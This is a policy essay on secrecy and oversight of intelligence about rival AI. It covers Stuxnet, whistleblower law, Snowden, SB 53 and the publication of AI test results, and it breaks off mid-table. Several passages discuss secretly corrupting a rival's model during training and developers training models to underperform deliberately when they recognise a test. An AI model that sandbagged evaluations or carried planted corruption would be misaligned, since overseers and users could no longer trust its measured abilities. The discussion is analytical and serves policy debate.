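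Public American assessments of Chinese AI have covered narrower questions than those politicians ask. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That means a probability of at least 95% that China has this aim, but the judgment doesn't cover how likely China is to achieve it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Outsiders could repeat many of its tests because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance, although CAISI had tested only one company's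 released models.

The secret assessments are likely to multiply. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with foreign uses of AI and policies on it, that threaten American security or competitiveness. Agencies need such instructions, and looking for threats is their job. But the president also promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" in the memorandum and accused competitors of caring little for human oversight, so analysts know which findings would be welcome. The Senate committee that examined Team B wrote that "policymakers must define the questions, not the answers". The memorandum provides for sharing findings with allies but does not require outside review of them.

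Wald suggested that agencies demand stronger evidence for a finding that might lead to war than for a routine one. This could have helped in 2002, but it would also make analysts adjust their conclusions to a policy, and too much caution could hide a real threat. Leaving the estimate alone and applying the higher standard to the decision would be safer. A 60% chance that a rival laboratory is close to automating AI research could justify more spying on it without justifying an attack.

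## The secret sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 President George W. Bush wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme, but after being wrong about Iraq's weapons he had little credibility left to accuse another country. He approved Olympic Games, a secret operation in which the United States and Israel used a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, to break the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It is the best-documented covert sabotage of a rival's technology programme, yet most of what the public knows about Bush's decision comes from anonymous officials.

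### What the worm did

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. By November 2009 Iran had installed 8,692 of them at an underground plant near the city of Natanz. The design was old and unreliable, and the journalist Zetter (2011) wrote that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year.

Stuxnet took over the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges' motors. It changed the motors' speed abruptly, breaking some of the centrifuges, and sent the control room false readings that showed everything running normally. Its makers hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own engineers. According to officials who took part in the operation, Iran dismissed some staff and came to distrust its instruments so much that it posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

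### How two presidents decided

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) gives the fullest account of the decision. It is based on interviews over 18 months with American, European and Israeli officials, all of whom spoke anonymously. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) reports that two Washington Post reporters published a similar account within days, also citing officials. The second account adds some support, but both may have relied on the same people. The next four paragraphs rely on Sanger's sources unless another source is named.

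Vice President Dick Cheney and others urged Bush to consider bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The administration reviewed the military options several times and concluded that an attack would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the military command responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing the worm. Bush was sceptical but had few alternatives, and he authorised it.

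The NSA wrote the worm with Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart. American officials involved Israel because it knew a great deal about Natanz and because they hoped a share in the operation would dissuade it from bombing the plant. The Americans tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003. They divided the tests among several government laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess the purpose. The first attacks came in 2008.

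Before Barack Obama took office in January 2009, Bush urged him to keep the operation going. Obama did, receiving updates every few weeks and authorising each new step. In the summer of 2010 the worm escaped from Natanz on an engineer's computer and began copying itself around the world. Cartwright, CIA director Leon Panetta and Panetta's deputy, Michael Morell, told Obama. One briefer said that the Israelis had probably modified the code and that "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, said he did not have enough information, and then ordered the attacks to continue.

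If this account is accurate, neither president could claim that the agencies had acted without his knowledge. Congress had wanted to rule out such a claim since 1974. But Sanger describes all three men who briefed Obama on the escape as crucial players in the operation. He mentions no independent adviser at the meeting who might have argued for stopping it.

Sanger's article does not name any lawyer who approved the operation or any legislator who was told about it. If it was covert action, the law required a presidential finding and notice to Congress, at least to the Gang of Eight. Both may have happened, but the government has not published a finding. Because Cartwright's unit was military, officials might instead have treated part of the work as a military activity. The rules for hidden cyber operations were unclear at the time.

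Nobody has publicly established who made the programming error, how much delay officials predicted beforehand, or what the operation cost. According to 2021 reporting excerpted by the blog Law in Action, Dutch intelligence also took part. The documentary *Zero Days* drew on CIA and NSA sources to describe Stuxnet as a small part of Nitro Zeus, a much larger plan to disable Iran by cyberattack, according to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*.

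The intelligence behind the decision was also more complicated than the danger officials described. The American estimate in 2012 was that Iran had suspended major parts of its work on building a weapon after 2003. Iran was accumulating uranium that it could later enrich for a bomb, so the sabotage could still make sense as a response to what Iran might decide in future. But voters had no chance to consider whether that was reason enough.

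### What the inspectors counted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had cameras at Natanz and published regular counts of the machines. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used these to look for damage. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that David Albright leads. The clearest signs were in one section of the plant, which held 18 groups of 164 centrifuges:

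| Date of count | Groups enriching uranium | Groups under vacuum but not enriching | Groups doing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 groups that Iran had disconnected by the end of January contained 1,804 centrifuges. These may not all have broken, and Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000. Zetter gives later estimates of between 1,000 and 2,000 replaced over a few months, compared with about 800 in a normal year. The inspectors could not ask why Iran was replacing so many, because their job was to track nuclear material, not equipment failures.

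Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge losses, but the counts don't prove it. A batch of badly made centrifuges might have failed together, although Albright and colleagues thought it odd that such machines would have lasted so long. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor equipment the worm targeted.

Sanger's sources said that in the summer of 2010, shortly after the worm escaped, it disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, but the inspectors' figures put the large loss about six months earlier. Across the plant, 31 groups were enriching or under vacuum in May 2010 and 29 in August, a difference of about 330 machines. Iran may have suffered a second loss and repaired it between the two counts, or the officials may have misremembered the order of events. If they did, they could also have been wrong about meetings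 that no outsider can check.

### How much time did it buy?

Obama administration officials estimated internally that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear effort by 18 months to two years. Most outside researchers estimated a much smaller effect.

In February 2011, Albright's institute judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and slowed the plant's expansion, but had not stopped or "even delay[ed] the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The Iran Times complained that Iran's PressTV had quoted only the part about the buildup and left out the institute's view that the effect was "significant". Iran had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and used up part of a limited supply of replacements.

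*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. It adds that, with hindsight, the worm might even have benefited Iran. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests the attacks may have done so by spurring Iran to enrich more uranium. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought the attacks had, at best, temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment.

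Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimated the delay at less than three months and concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. Breaking into a computer is cheap, but damaging machinery requires an understanding of the physical process, which engineers often carry in their heads. The attackers therefore needed human spies, who are expensive and at risk of capture. Slayton added that both sides valued Iran's programme so highly that the costs may not have mattered to them. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and therefore a poor basis for general claims about who has the advantage in cyberspace.

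These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, so estimates based only on output show almost no delay. But the plant was producing much less than its design allowed, and it might have produced more without the worm. The officials' figure could account for expansion that never happened, but they did not publish their calculation. People who had worked on the operation also had reason to rate it highly.

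The operation may also have persuaded Israel not to bomb Natanz in those years. If so, it was very valuable even if it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only three months. Israel did not attack, but it may have had other reasons. The programme survived in any case, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

### How the secret came out

A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm, and one of its researchers, Sergey Ulasen, described it on a public security forum on 12 July 2010. Security companies around the world then analysed the code and worked out what it did, but they could not tell from it who had made it. In November Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

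Americans did not learn until June 2012, about four years after the first attacks, that their government was responsible. Sanger had shown his findings to the White House before publishing and withheld some details at officials' request. Obama had worried that if the United States admitted using such weapons, other countries and hackers would feel justified in using them too. This was a serious reason for secrecy, but it would have applied equally if the operation had failed completely.

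Some legislators publicly attacked the leak, accusing the White House of releasing secrets to help Obama's re-election campaign, according to *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright* (Craig, Sloan and Gants, 2017). Within days of Sanger's article, Attorney General Eric Holder ordered a criminal investigation and assigned it to two federal prosecutors rather than appointing an independent prosecutor.

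### General Cartwright's case

Cartwright had retired in 2011 as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. On 2 November 2012 FBI agents showed him 37 passages from Sanger's book about the operation. He denied being the source of any of them or discussing classified information with Sanger. The agents then showed him emails that contradicted him. He lost consciousness and went to hospital. Three days later he admitted giving and confirming classified information to Sanger and confirming some to a second reporter, Daniel Klaidman.

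In October 2016 Cartwright pleaded guilty to making false statements to the FBI. Prosecutors did not charge him with the disclosures themselves, but he admitted them, and prosecutors cited them in the *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2017) when asking for 24 months in prison. The public version of the memorandum does not name Olympic Games or Iran. Prosecutors put the substance of his disclosures in a classified addendum.

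Cartwright's lawyers argued that he had been trying to protect secrets. Sanger wrote to the judge that he had nearly finished his research when the White House advised him to interview Cartwright, and that Cartwright's warnings had influenced what he left out. Officials often talk to reporters to prevent more harmful disclosures. Prosecutors replied that nobody had authorised Cartwright to do so, and that he would not have lied if he had thought it was allowed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when the story broke, was among those who asked the judge not to send him to prison.

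Obama pardoned Cartwright on 17 January 2017, before the judge sentenced him. His guilty plea had already closed the investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Former general pleads guilty in false statements probe* (2016).

So the government publicly called only one person to account over Olympic Games, for lying about talking to reporters. No official answered in public for the worm's escape, the decision to continue afterwards or the doubtful results. The intelligence committees may have asked hard questions in private, which could satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability. But voters cannot tell whether they did, and Obama's 2012 opponents had no official record of the operation to criticise.

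An open attack is easier to judge than a secret one because other governments know whom to hold responsible. They knew at once when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, an attack the Carnegie Endowment compares with Stuxnet as a use of preventive force.

### Would an AI project be a similar target?

Natanz was unusually easy to study. Its location had been public since about 2003, inspectors visited regularly, and the attackers owned centrifuges of the same design. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, but no inspectors count its equipment failures, so even the attackers might not know whether they had succeeded. An AI laboratory is an easier target in one respect. Much of what an attacker needs to know about training a model is stored on computers, where hackers can copy it, whereas the Natanz attackers needed people on the ground. AI systems can do some of the skilled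 work that made Stuxnet expensive, though they can also help defenders.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within months, despite international sanctions. An AI laboratory could often recover faster from a spoiled training run, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. They might lose only a few days if they noticed the fault quickly, but a subtle fault could waste months because they might mistake it for an ordinary failure. Iran's centrifuges, too, often broke without sabotage. Destroyed chips would be harder to replace, especially for a country under export controls, though even then the researchers would keep what they had learned.

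Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, but it was designed to do damage only where it found particular equipment. An attack on an AI data centre's power or cooling could also harm hospitals or businesses that rent computers in the same building. Corrupted models could spread further. If American hackers secretly corrupted a DeepSeek model during training and DeepSeek then published it openly, American users might download it.

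Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that hostile countries might feel entitled to attack American infrastructure, perhaps with a modified Stuxnet. Hackers whom American officials linked to Iran later disrupted the websites of American banks. The Times of Israel describes this as retaliation for Stuxnet, although Iran was also under heavy sanctions at the time. A country whose AI project had been sabotaged could retaliate against American laboratories, which are at least as exposed and probably worth more. It is unclear whether AI makes such attacks easier overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI automation helps defenders more, because attackers depend on creative deception.

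Iran's government owned Natanz and ran it in defiance of the United Nations Security Council. Even so, a Red Cross teaching case by D'Ascanio (2015) leaves open whether the attack broke the UN Charter and whether the centrifuges were a legitimate military target. The legal case for attacking an AI company would usually be weaker. The company might have foreign shareholders and sell most of its services to civilians, and no Security Council resolution forbids it from training a model. After an attack, its owners could hire investigators and publish the findings, or keep quiet to avoid alarming customers.

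The public learned about Stuxnet because the worm escaped, outside experts examined it, inspectors had counted the broken machines and officials talked to reporters. Sabotage confined to an AI company's computers would leave outsiders no code to examine and no inspectors' counts. If the company mistook the damage for an ordinary fault, only an official who knew about the operation could reveal it.

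## Whistleblowers and leaks as the last check, 2013 to 2026

An official who finds wrongdoing in a secret programme can report it lawfully or leak it to the press. A lawful report goes to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct in an agency, and then to the intelligence committees of Congress, and the information stays secret. A leak can reach the public, but it is usually a crime.

### The lawful route

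The U.S. Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 so that employees and contractors could report problems to it without exposing classified information. The act covers an "urgent concern", which can be:

- a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information;
- a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of an important fact;
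- retaliation against someone who reported an urgent concern.

Differences of opinion about public policy don't count as grounds for a whistleblower complaint. An analyst who thinks the government exaggerates China's progress in AI would therefore need something more, such as evidence that an official had misled Congress.

The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency or department has seven more days to forward it to the committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency and get its instructions on how to contact them securely. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, calls this an unnecessary hurdle. Some instructions are reasonable, since a careless email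 could expose the secret, but an agency can delay a complaint by not issuing them.

ODNI's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* describes freedom from retaliation as a right under the 1998 act. However, the Congressional Research Service (2018) dates the first specific protections to Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in 2012. The directive barred agencies from punishing whistleblowers, including by revoking their clearances. Congress put its provisions into law in 2014 and extended protection to contractors' employees in 2018. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can eventually ask three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head.

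In 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting intelligence director withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and the acting director released it under public pressure. The House then impeached Trump, who fired Atkinson in 2020.

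Congress later passed a law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, that gave inspectors general the authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. A president could still dismiss an inspector general who made an unwelcome decision. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (April 2026), Gabbard, then the intelligence director, accused Atkinson of taking part in a conspiracy against Trump.

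### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

By then an intelligence official had filed a complaint against Gabbard herself. The May 2025 complaint alleged that she had withheld access to classified information for political reasons. The intelligence community's watchdog at the time thought the allegation did not appear credible, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight on 2 February 2026, more than eight months after it was filed.

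The whistleblower's lawyer accused Gabbard of stonewalling. Her office rejected this and said it was dealing with unique circumstances, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Whistleblower Complaint About Tulsi Gabbard Stalls* (2026). The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, gave her some support. According to KRDO, he wrote that the intelligence report behind the complaint was the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern case his office had received, and that officials would normally brief the Gang of Eight on such material only orally. Fox also reported Gabbard's explanation that her acting general counsel had never told her she had to give the whistleblower security instructions.

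Two of the eight, the Democrats Mark Warner and Jim Himes, objected in a letter of 24 February (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that Gabbard had still not issued the instructions, which the law requires even when an inspector general finds a complaint not credible. The complaint they received was heavily redacted. Gabbard's office had also refused to show them the intelligence report, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions with advisers. They called this refusal unprecedented.

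Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* credits front-page articles with forcing the complaint out. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight on the same day as the Journal's report, so the newspaper's enquiries may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it. The allegation against Gabbard may well have been wrong, but the whistleblower was legally entitled to put it to the committees, and for eight months that entitlement had little practical effect.

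The inspectors general are also less secure than they were. Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and his administration put a hold on funding for their council in 2025 (Newhouse, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, 2026). In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst, told senators that officials had ordered investigations of people for protesting immigration raids. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) alleges that she raised her concerns internally and suffered reprisals that drove her out of the bureau.

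### What Snowden's leak changed

Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents he had given to journalists. The first was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom and for how long, but not what the callers said.

The official overseers already knew that the NSA was collecting telephone records in bulk. A secret court had approved the collection since 2006, and the intelligence committees had received briefings. Other members of Congress could in principle read a classified description before voting to renew the law, although the House committee did not pass the 2011 version on to them. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, thought the public would be shocked but could only hint at why. In March 2013 he asked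 the intelligence director, James Clapper, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so. Clapper later apologised for the answer.

Snowden would have gained little by reporting the telephone programme to the committees, because most of their members already knew about and supported it. He also had weaker protection than a government employee, because the 2012 directive did not protect contractors from losing their jobs. And he knew what had happened to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained through official channels about waste and privacy violations. Prosecutors later charged Drake under the Espionage Act, though the case collapsed in 2011.

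The leak made a lawsuit possible. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. The leaked order gave that proof to Verizon's customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had already found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 and provided for outside lawyers to argue before the secret court in important cases.

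The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Officials alleged grave harm, saying that terrorists had changed how they communicated. The detailed damage assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot check these claims. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, accused the committee of factual errors. But Snowden's disclosures clearly went beyond domestic surveillance. For example, he told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had hacked computers in China, and foreign spying is the agency's job.

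The telephone records disclosure is strong evidence that leaks can correct mistakes that secret oversight misses, in this case for seven years. That disclosure would have been just as effective without the ones about China.

### Why the Espionage Act ignores motive

Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to wilfully give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, if the giver has reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to 10 years in prison. A related law on codes and intercepted messages, which covers much of the NSA's work, does not require any reason to expect harm. Snowden remains in Russia, which gave him citizenship in 2022.

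Congress did not include an exception in the Espionage Act for disclosures that benefit the public, and courts have not created one. They interpret the act's word "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, so a good motive is no defence and judges usually exclude evidence of it. At his trial in 1973, Daniel Ellsberg tried to tell the jury why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the judge stopped him. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a magazine, and rejected the argument that the act applies only to spies.

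A public-interest defence would let any of the millions of people with clearances release a secret and hope for a sympathetic jury. Prosecutors might also have to reveal further secrets to prove that the disclosure caused harm. These are good reasons to keep the defence narrow, but not to exclude it when a court has found the exposed programme illegal. In 2020 Gabbard, then a member of Congress, sponsored a bill that would have let defendants explain their purpose to the jury, but it did not pass.

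### Can a leak be legitimate?

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that judges and legislators cannot control state secrecy well, because they depend on the executive for information and expertise. This leaves unauthorised disclosure as the most effective check. But it also gives power to officials and reporters whom nobody elected and who may see only part of the picture. Sagar would accept a disclosure that meets five conditions:

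- It reveals a serious abuse of public authority.
- The evidence is clear and convincing.
- The threat to public safety is not disproportionate.
- The leaker discloses no more than necessary.
- The leaker comes forward by name, so that the public can judge the motive.

Snowden gave his name and had official documents as evidence, but he disclosed far more than he needed to. Whether he exposed an abuse is harder to decide, because one court had approved the telephone programme and another later found it unlawful.

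Anonymous leakers do not meet the last condition. The people who told reporters in 2026 that the NSA was slowing the release of AI models did not give their names, so readers could not tell whether they were worried officials or people who wanted to weaken the agency. Sagar recognises that fear of retaliation makes this condition hard to meet.

Some critics think Sagar allows too much leaking. Gabriel Schoenfeld argued in *Necessary Secrets* (2010) that leakers override the officials voters chose to make these decisions. The philosopher Candice Delmas allows more than Sagar. She calls leaking a kind of political vigilantism, but thinks it can be justified when it reveals something the public ought to know and debate, even if nobody abused their authority. The legal scholar David Pozen doubts that leaks are mainly a check on the government. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) he argues that the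 executive tolerates most leaks because senior officials find them useful. Sagar replied that the government often fails to punish leakers because it cannot catch them. The prosecution and pardon of General Cartwright fit parts of both accounts.

Delmas's test could justify leaking a secret estimate that a rival is a year from automating AI research, because the public has a strong interest in debating it. Sagar's test would not, unless someone had abused their authority, for example by falsifying the estimate. Sagar's test is safer here because almost any important estimate would meet Delmas's first requirement, and a leaker who has seen only the finished document may not know which sentence would identify an informant.

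### Protection for AI employees

Employees of AI companies may discover dangers before any government does. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that whistleblower laws protected reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

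California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly solves this problem. Any employee of a frontier AI developer can report a violation of the act, such as a misleading safety statement. Employees responsible for managing the most serious safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The National Law Review notes that companies may not use contracts to stop them.

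The protection is narrow, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of weapons, an AI system committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping control. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

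SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so an employee who thinks an intelligence agency is using a model legally but recklessly cannot report that use as a catastrophic risk.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further. Employees and independent contractors could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, as well as security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. They could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, and a company that punished them would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could still leave out some outside evaluators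 and people who report violations of state AI laws.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

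Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives anyone a right to disclose classified information. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no procedure for disclosing secrets, so an employee who described a classified test to a congressional aide who lacked a clearance would probably lose its protection. A government nondisclosure agreement must state that it does not override existing rights to report to Congress or an inspector general, but it creates no new rights. The bill would also restrain only employers, so it would not stop the government from suspending an employee's clearance, and the company might then have no work for that person.

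### An engineer with doubts

Suppose an engineer with a clearance works for an AI company that has a contract with the NSA. A secret NSA assessment concludes that the company's new model cannot break into a well-defended network on its own. The engineer knows that the testers stopped every attempt after one hour. In the company's own tests, the model succeeded after six hours. The company plans to release the model in 30 days.

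She can start by raising her objection with the testers and any cleared managers who already know about the assessment. She should also put it in writing on a classified system so that a later investigator can find it.

If they refuse to repeat the test, she can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2021) gives this right to NSA staff and employees of NSA contractors. She might not qualify if her company had only lent the model for testing under a voluntary agreement.

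Her complaint also has to describe an urgent concern. A claim that the model is more dangerous than the NSA thinks could look like a difference of opinion. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the testers knew the time limit made their result unreliable and left that out of the assessment. Her case would be stronger still if an official who knew about the problem had told Congress that the testing was thorough.

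She may have another option, because the company's own six-hour tests are not government information and so are not normally classified. If managing such risks is part of her job, and she reasonably believes the model could cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, she can report those results to California's attorney general. She would have to leave out the NSA's test and its conclusion, so she could not answer if the attorney general asked whether the government had already found the model safe.

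She could also publish an article about how short tests underestimate AI models in general, although her secrecy agreement might require the government to review it first. If she told a reporter what the NSA had concluded, she could go to prison, even if she was right about the model.

If the inspector general and the defence secretary both used all the time the law allows, the committees would receive her complaint after 21 days. They could question the NSA's director about the one-hour limit but could not order a new test or delay the release, by then nine days away.

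## What to hide and what to publish about rival AI, 2022 to 2026

Senior officials who want to make a secret public can declassify it instead of leaking it. In late 2021 the Biden administration began releasing intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. Since 2025 officials and members of Congress have made a series of claims about Chinese AI, but they still keep much of their evidence secret, often for good reasons.

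### The argument for secrecy

An official who wants estimates of a rival's AI to stay secret could argue as follows:

1. Publishing an estimate can expose sources and methods, which may take years to replace.
2. It shows the rival what the government knows and fears, and also what it has missed.
3. Publishing the tests behind an estimate helps developers pass them without making their models safer, and lets hostile hackers copy them.
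4. News that a rival is close may make every country race faster.
5. Officials cannot always tell which detail will do the damage, and they can't take a disclosure back.
6. They should therefore keep such estimates and tests secret unless they have a strong reason to release them.

Disclosure can destroy a source. In May 1927 British ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, warns that every declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is spying on, however carefully officials edit it. The Insider notes that allies may also stop sharing secrets with a government that seems careless with them.

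Many judgments about rival AI do not depend on informants. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, needed only the published weights of DeepSeek's models to compare them with American ones. The danger to sources is a reason to withhold an informant's report about an unreleased model, but it is not a reason to withhold the result of a test that any well-equipped laboratory could repeat.

What a rival learns from a disclosure depends on what it already knows. Chinese developers know how good their own models are and can try most American ones, so they would learn little from a published estimate that they trail by seven months. They would learn much more from a list of the Chinese data centres that American satellites have found, because they could work out which ones remained hidden. Secrecy can also make a rival more curious. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China had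 a further motive to steal Anthropic's Mythos model because nobody there could try it.

Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, but the rules of a test don't lose theirs in the same way, so a tester can publish the rules and keep the questions secret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has worked like this for years, which has let the public see how fast the danger is growing without teaching anyone to hack. In May 2024 it reported how five models had done on more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, and gave the models colour names to hide which company had made them. In December 2025 it reported that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

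An official might reply that a developer who knows the threshold can tune a model to score just below it. If the test questions are secret, though, the developer would have to make the model less capable, which is partly the purpose of the threshold, or train it to underperform whenever it recognises a test. Deliberate underperformance is a real danger, but hiding the threshold does little to prevent it, because a dishonest developer could train the model to hide as much of its ability as possible.

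Secrecy can speed up a race too. In the late 1950s American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. President Dwight Eisenhower had spy plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt this, but he would not release them. In September 1961 the agencies concluded, with help from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. By then Kennedy was president and had ordered more missiles.

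The point about unforeseen damage is the hardest to answer. A rival might combine several harmless details to identify a source, and an outsider can't judge this risk without knowing what else is secret. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments. But officials could use this reasoning to hide almost anything, so there is good reason to have someone with access, such as a judge or a cleared panel, check each refusal.

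### Secrets the public can later judge

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a democracy may keep secrets if citizens can debate which kinds of secret their government should keep, and why. He suggested that officials can make this debate possible by keeping a secret only for a time, or by revealing part of it, such as the general policy but not the details of an operation.

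The legal scholar David Pozen distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). If people know that the government has a test for dangerous models but don't know the questions, the secret is shallow, and they can still demand a review or vote for a party that promises one. A secret is deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. Pozen treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

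In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi argued that voters have more reason to trust leaders with secrets if legislators, journalists and freedom-of-information laws can expose abuses later. Leaders who expect abuses to be exposed also have a reason to behave well.

On these principles, the government could treat different facts about AI differently:

| Information | Harm from publishing it | How long the harm lasts | What officials could publish at once |
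|---|---|---|---|
| An informant's identity | Arrest or death | The informant's lifetime or longer | Nothing |
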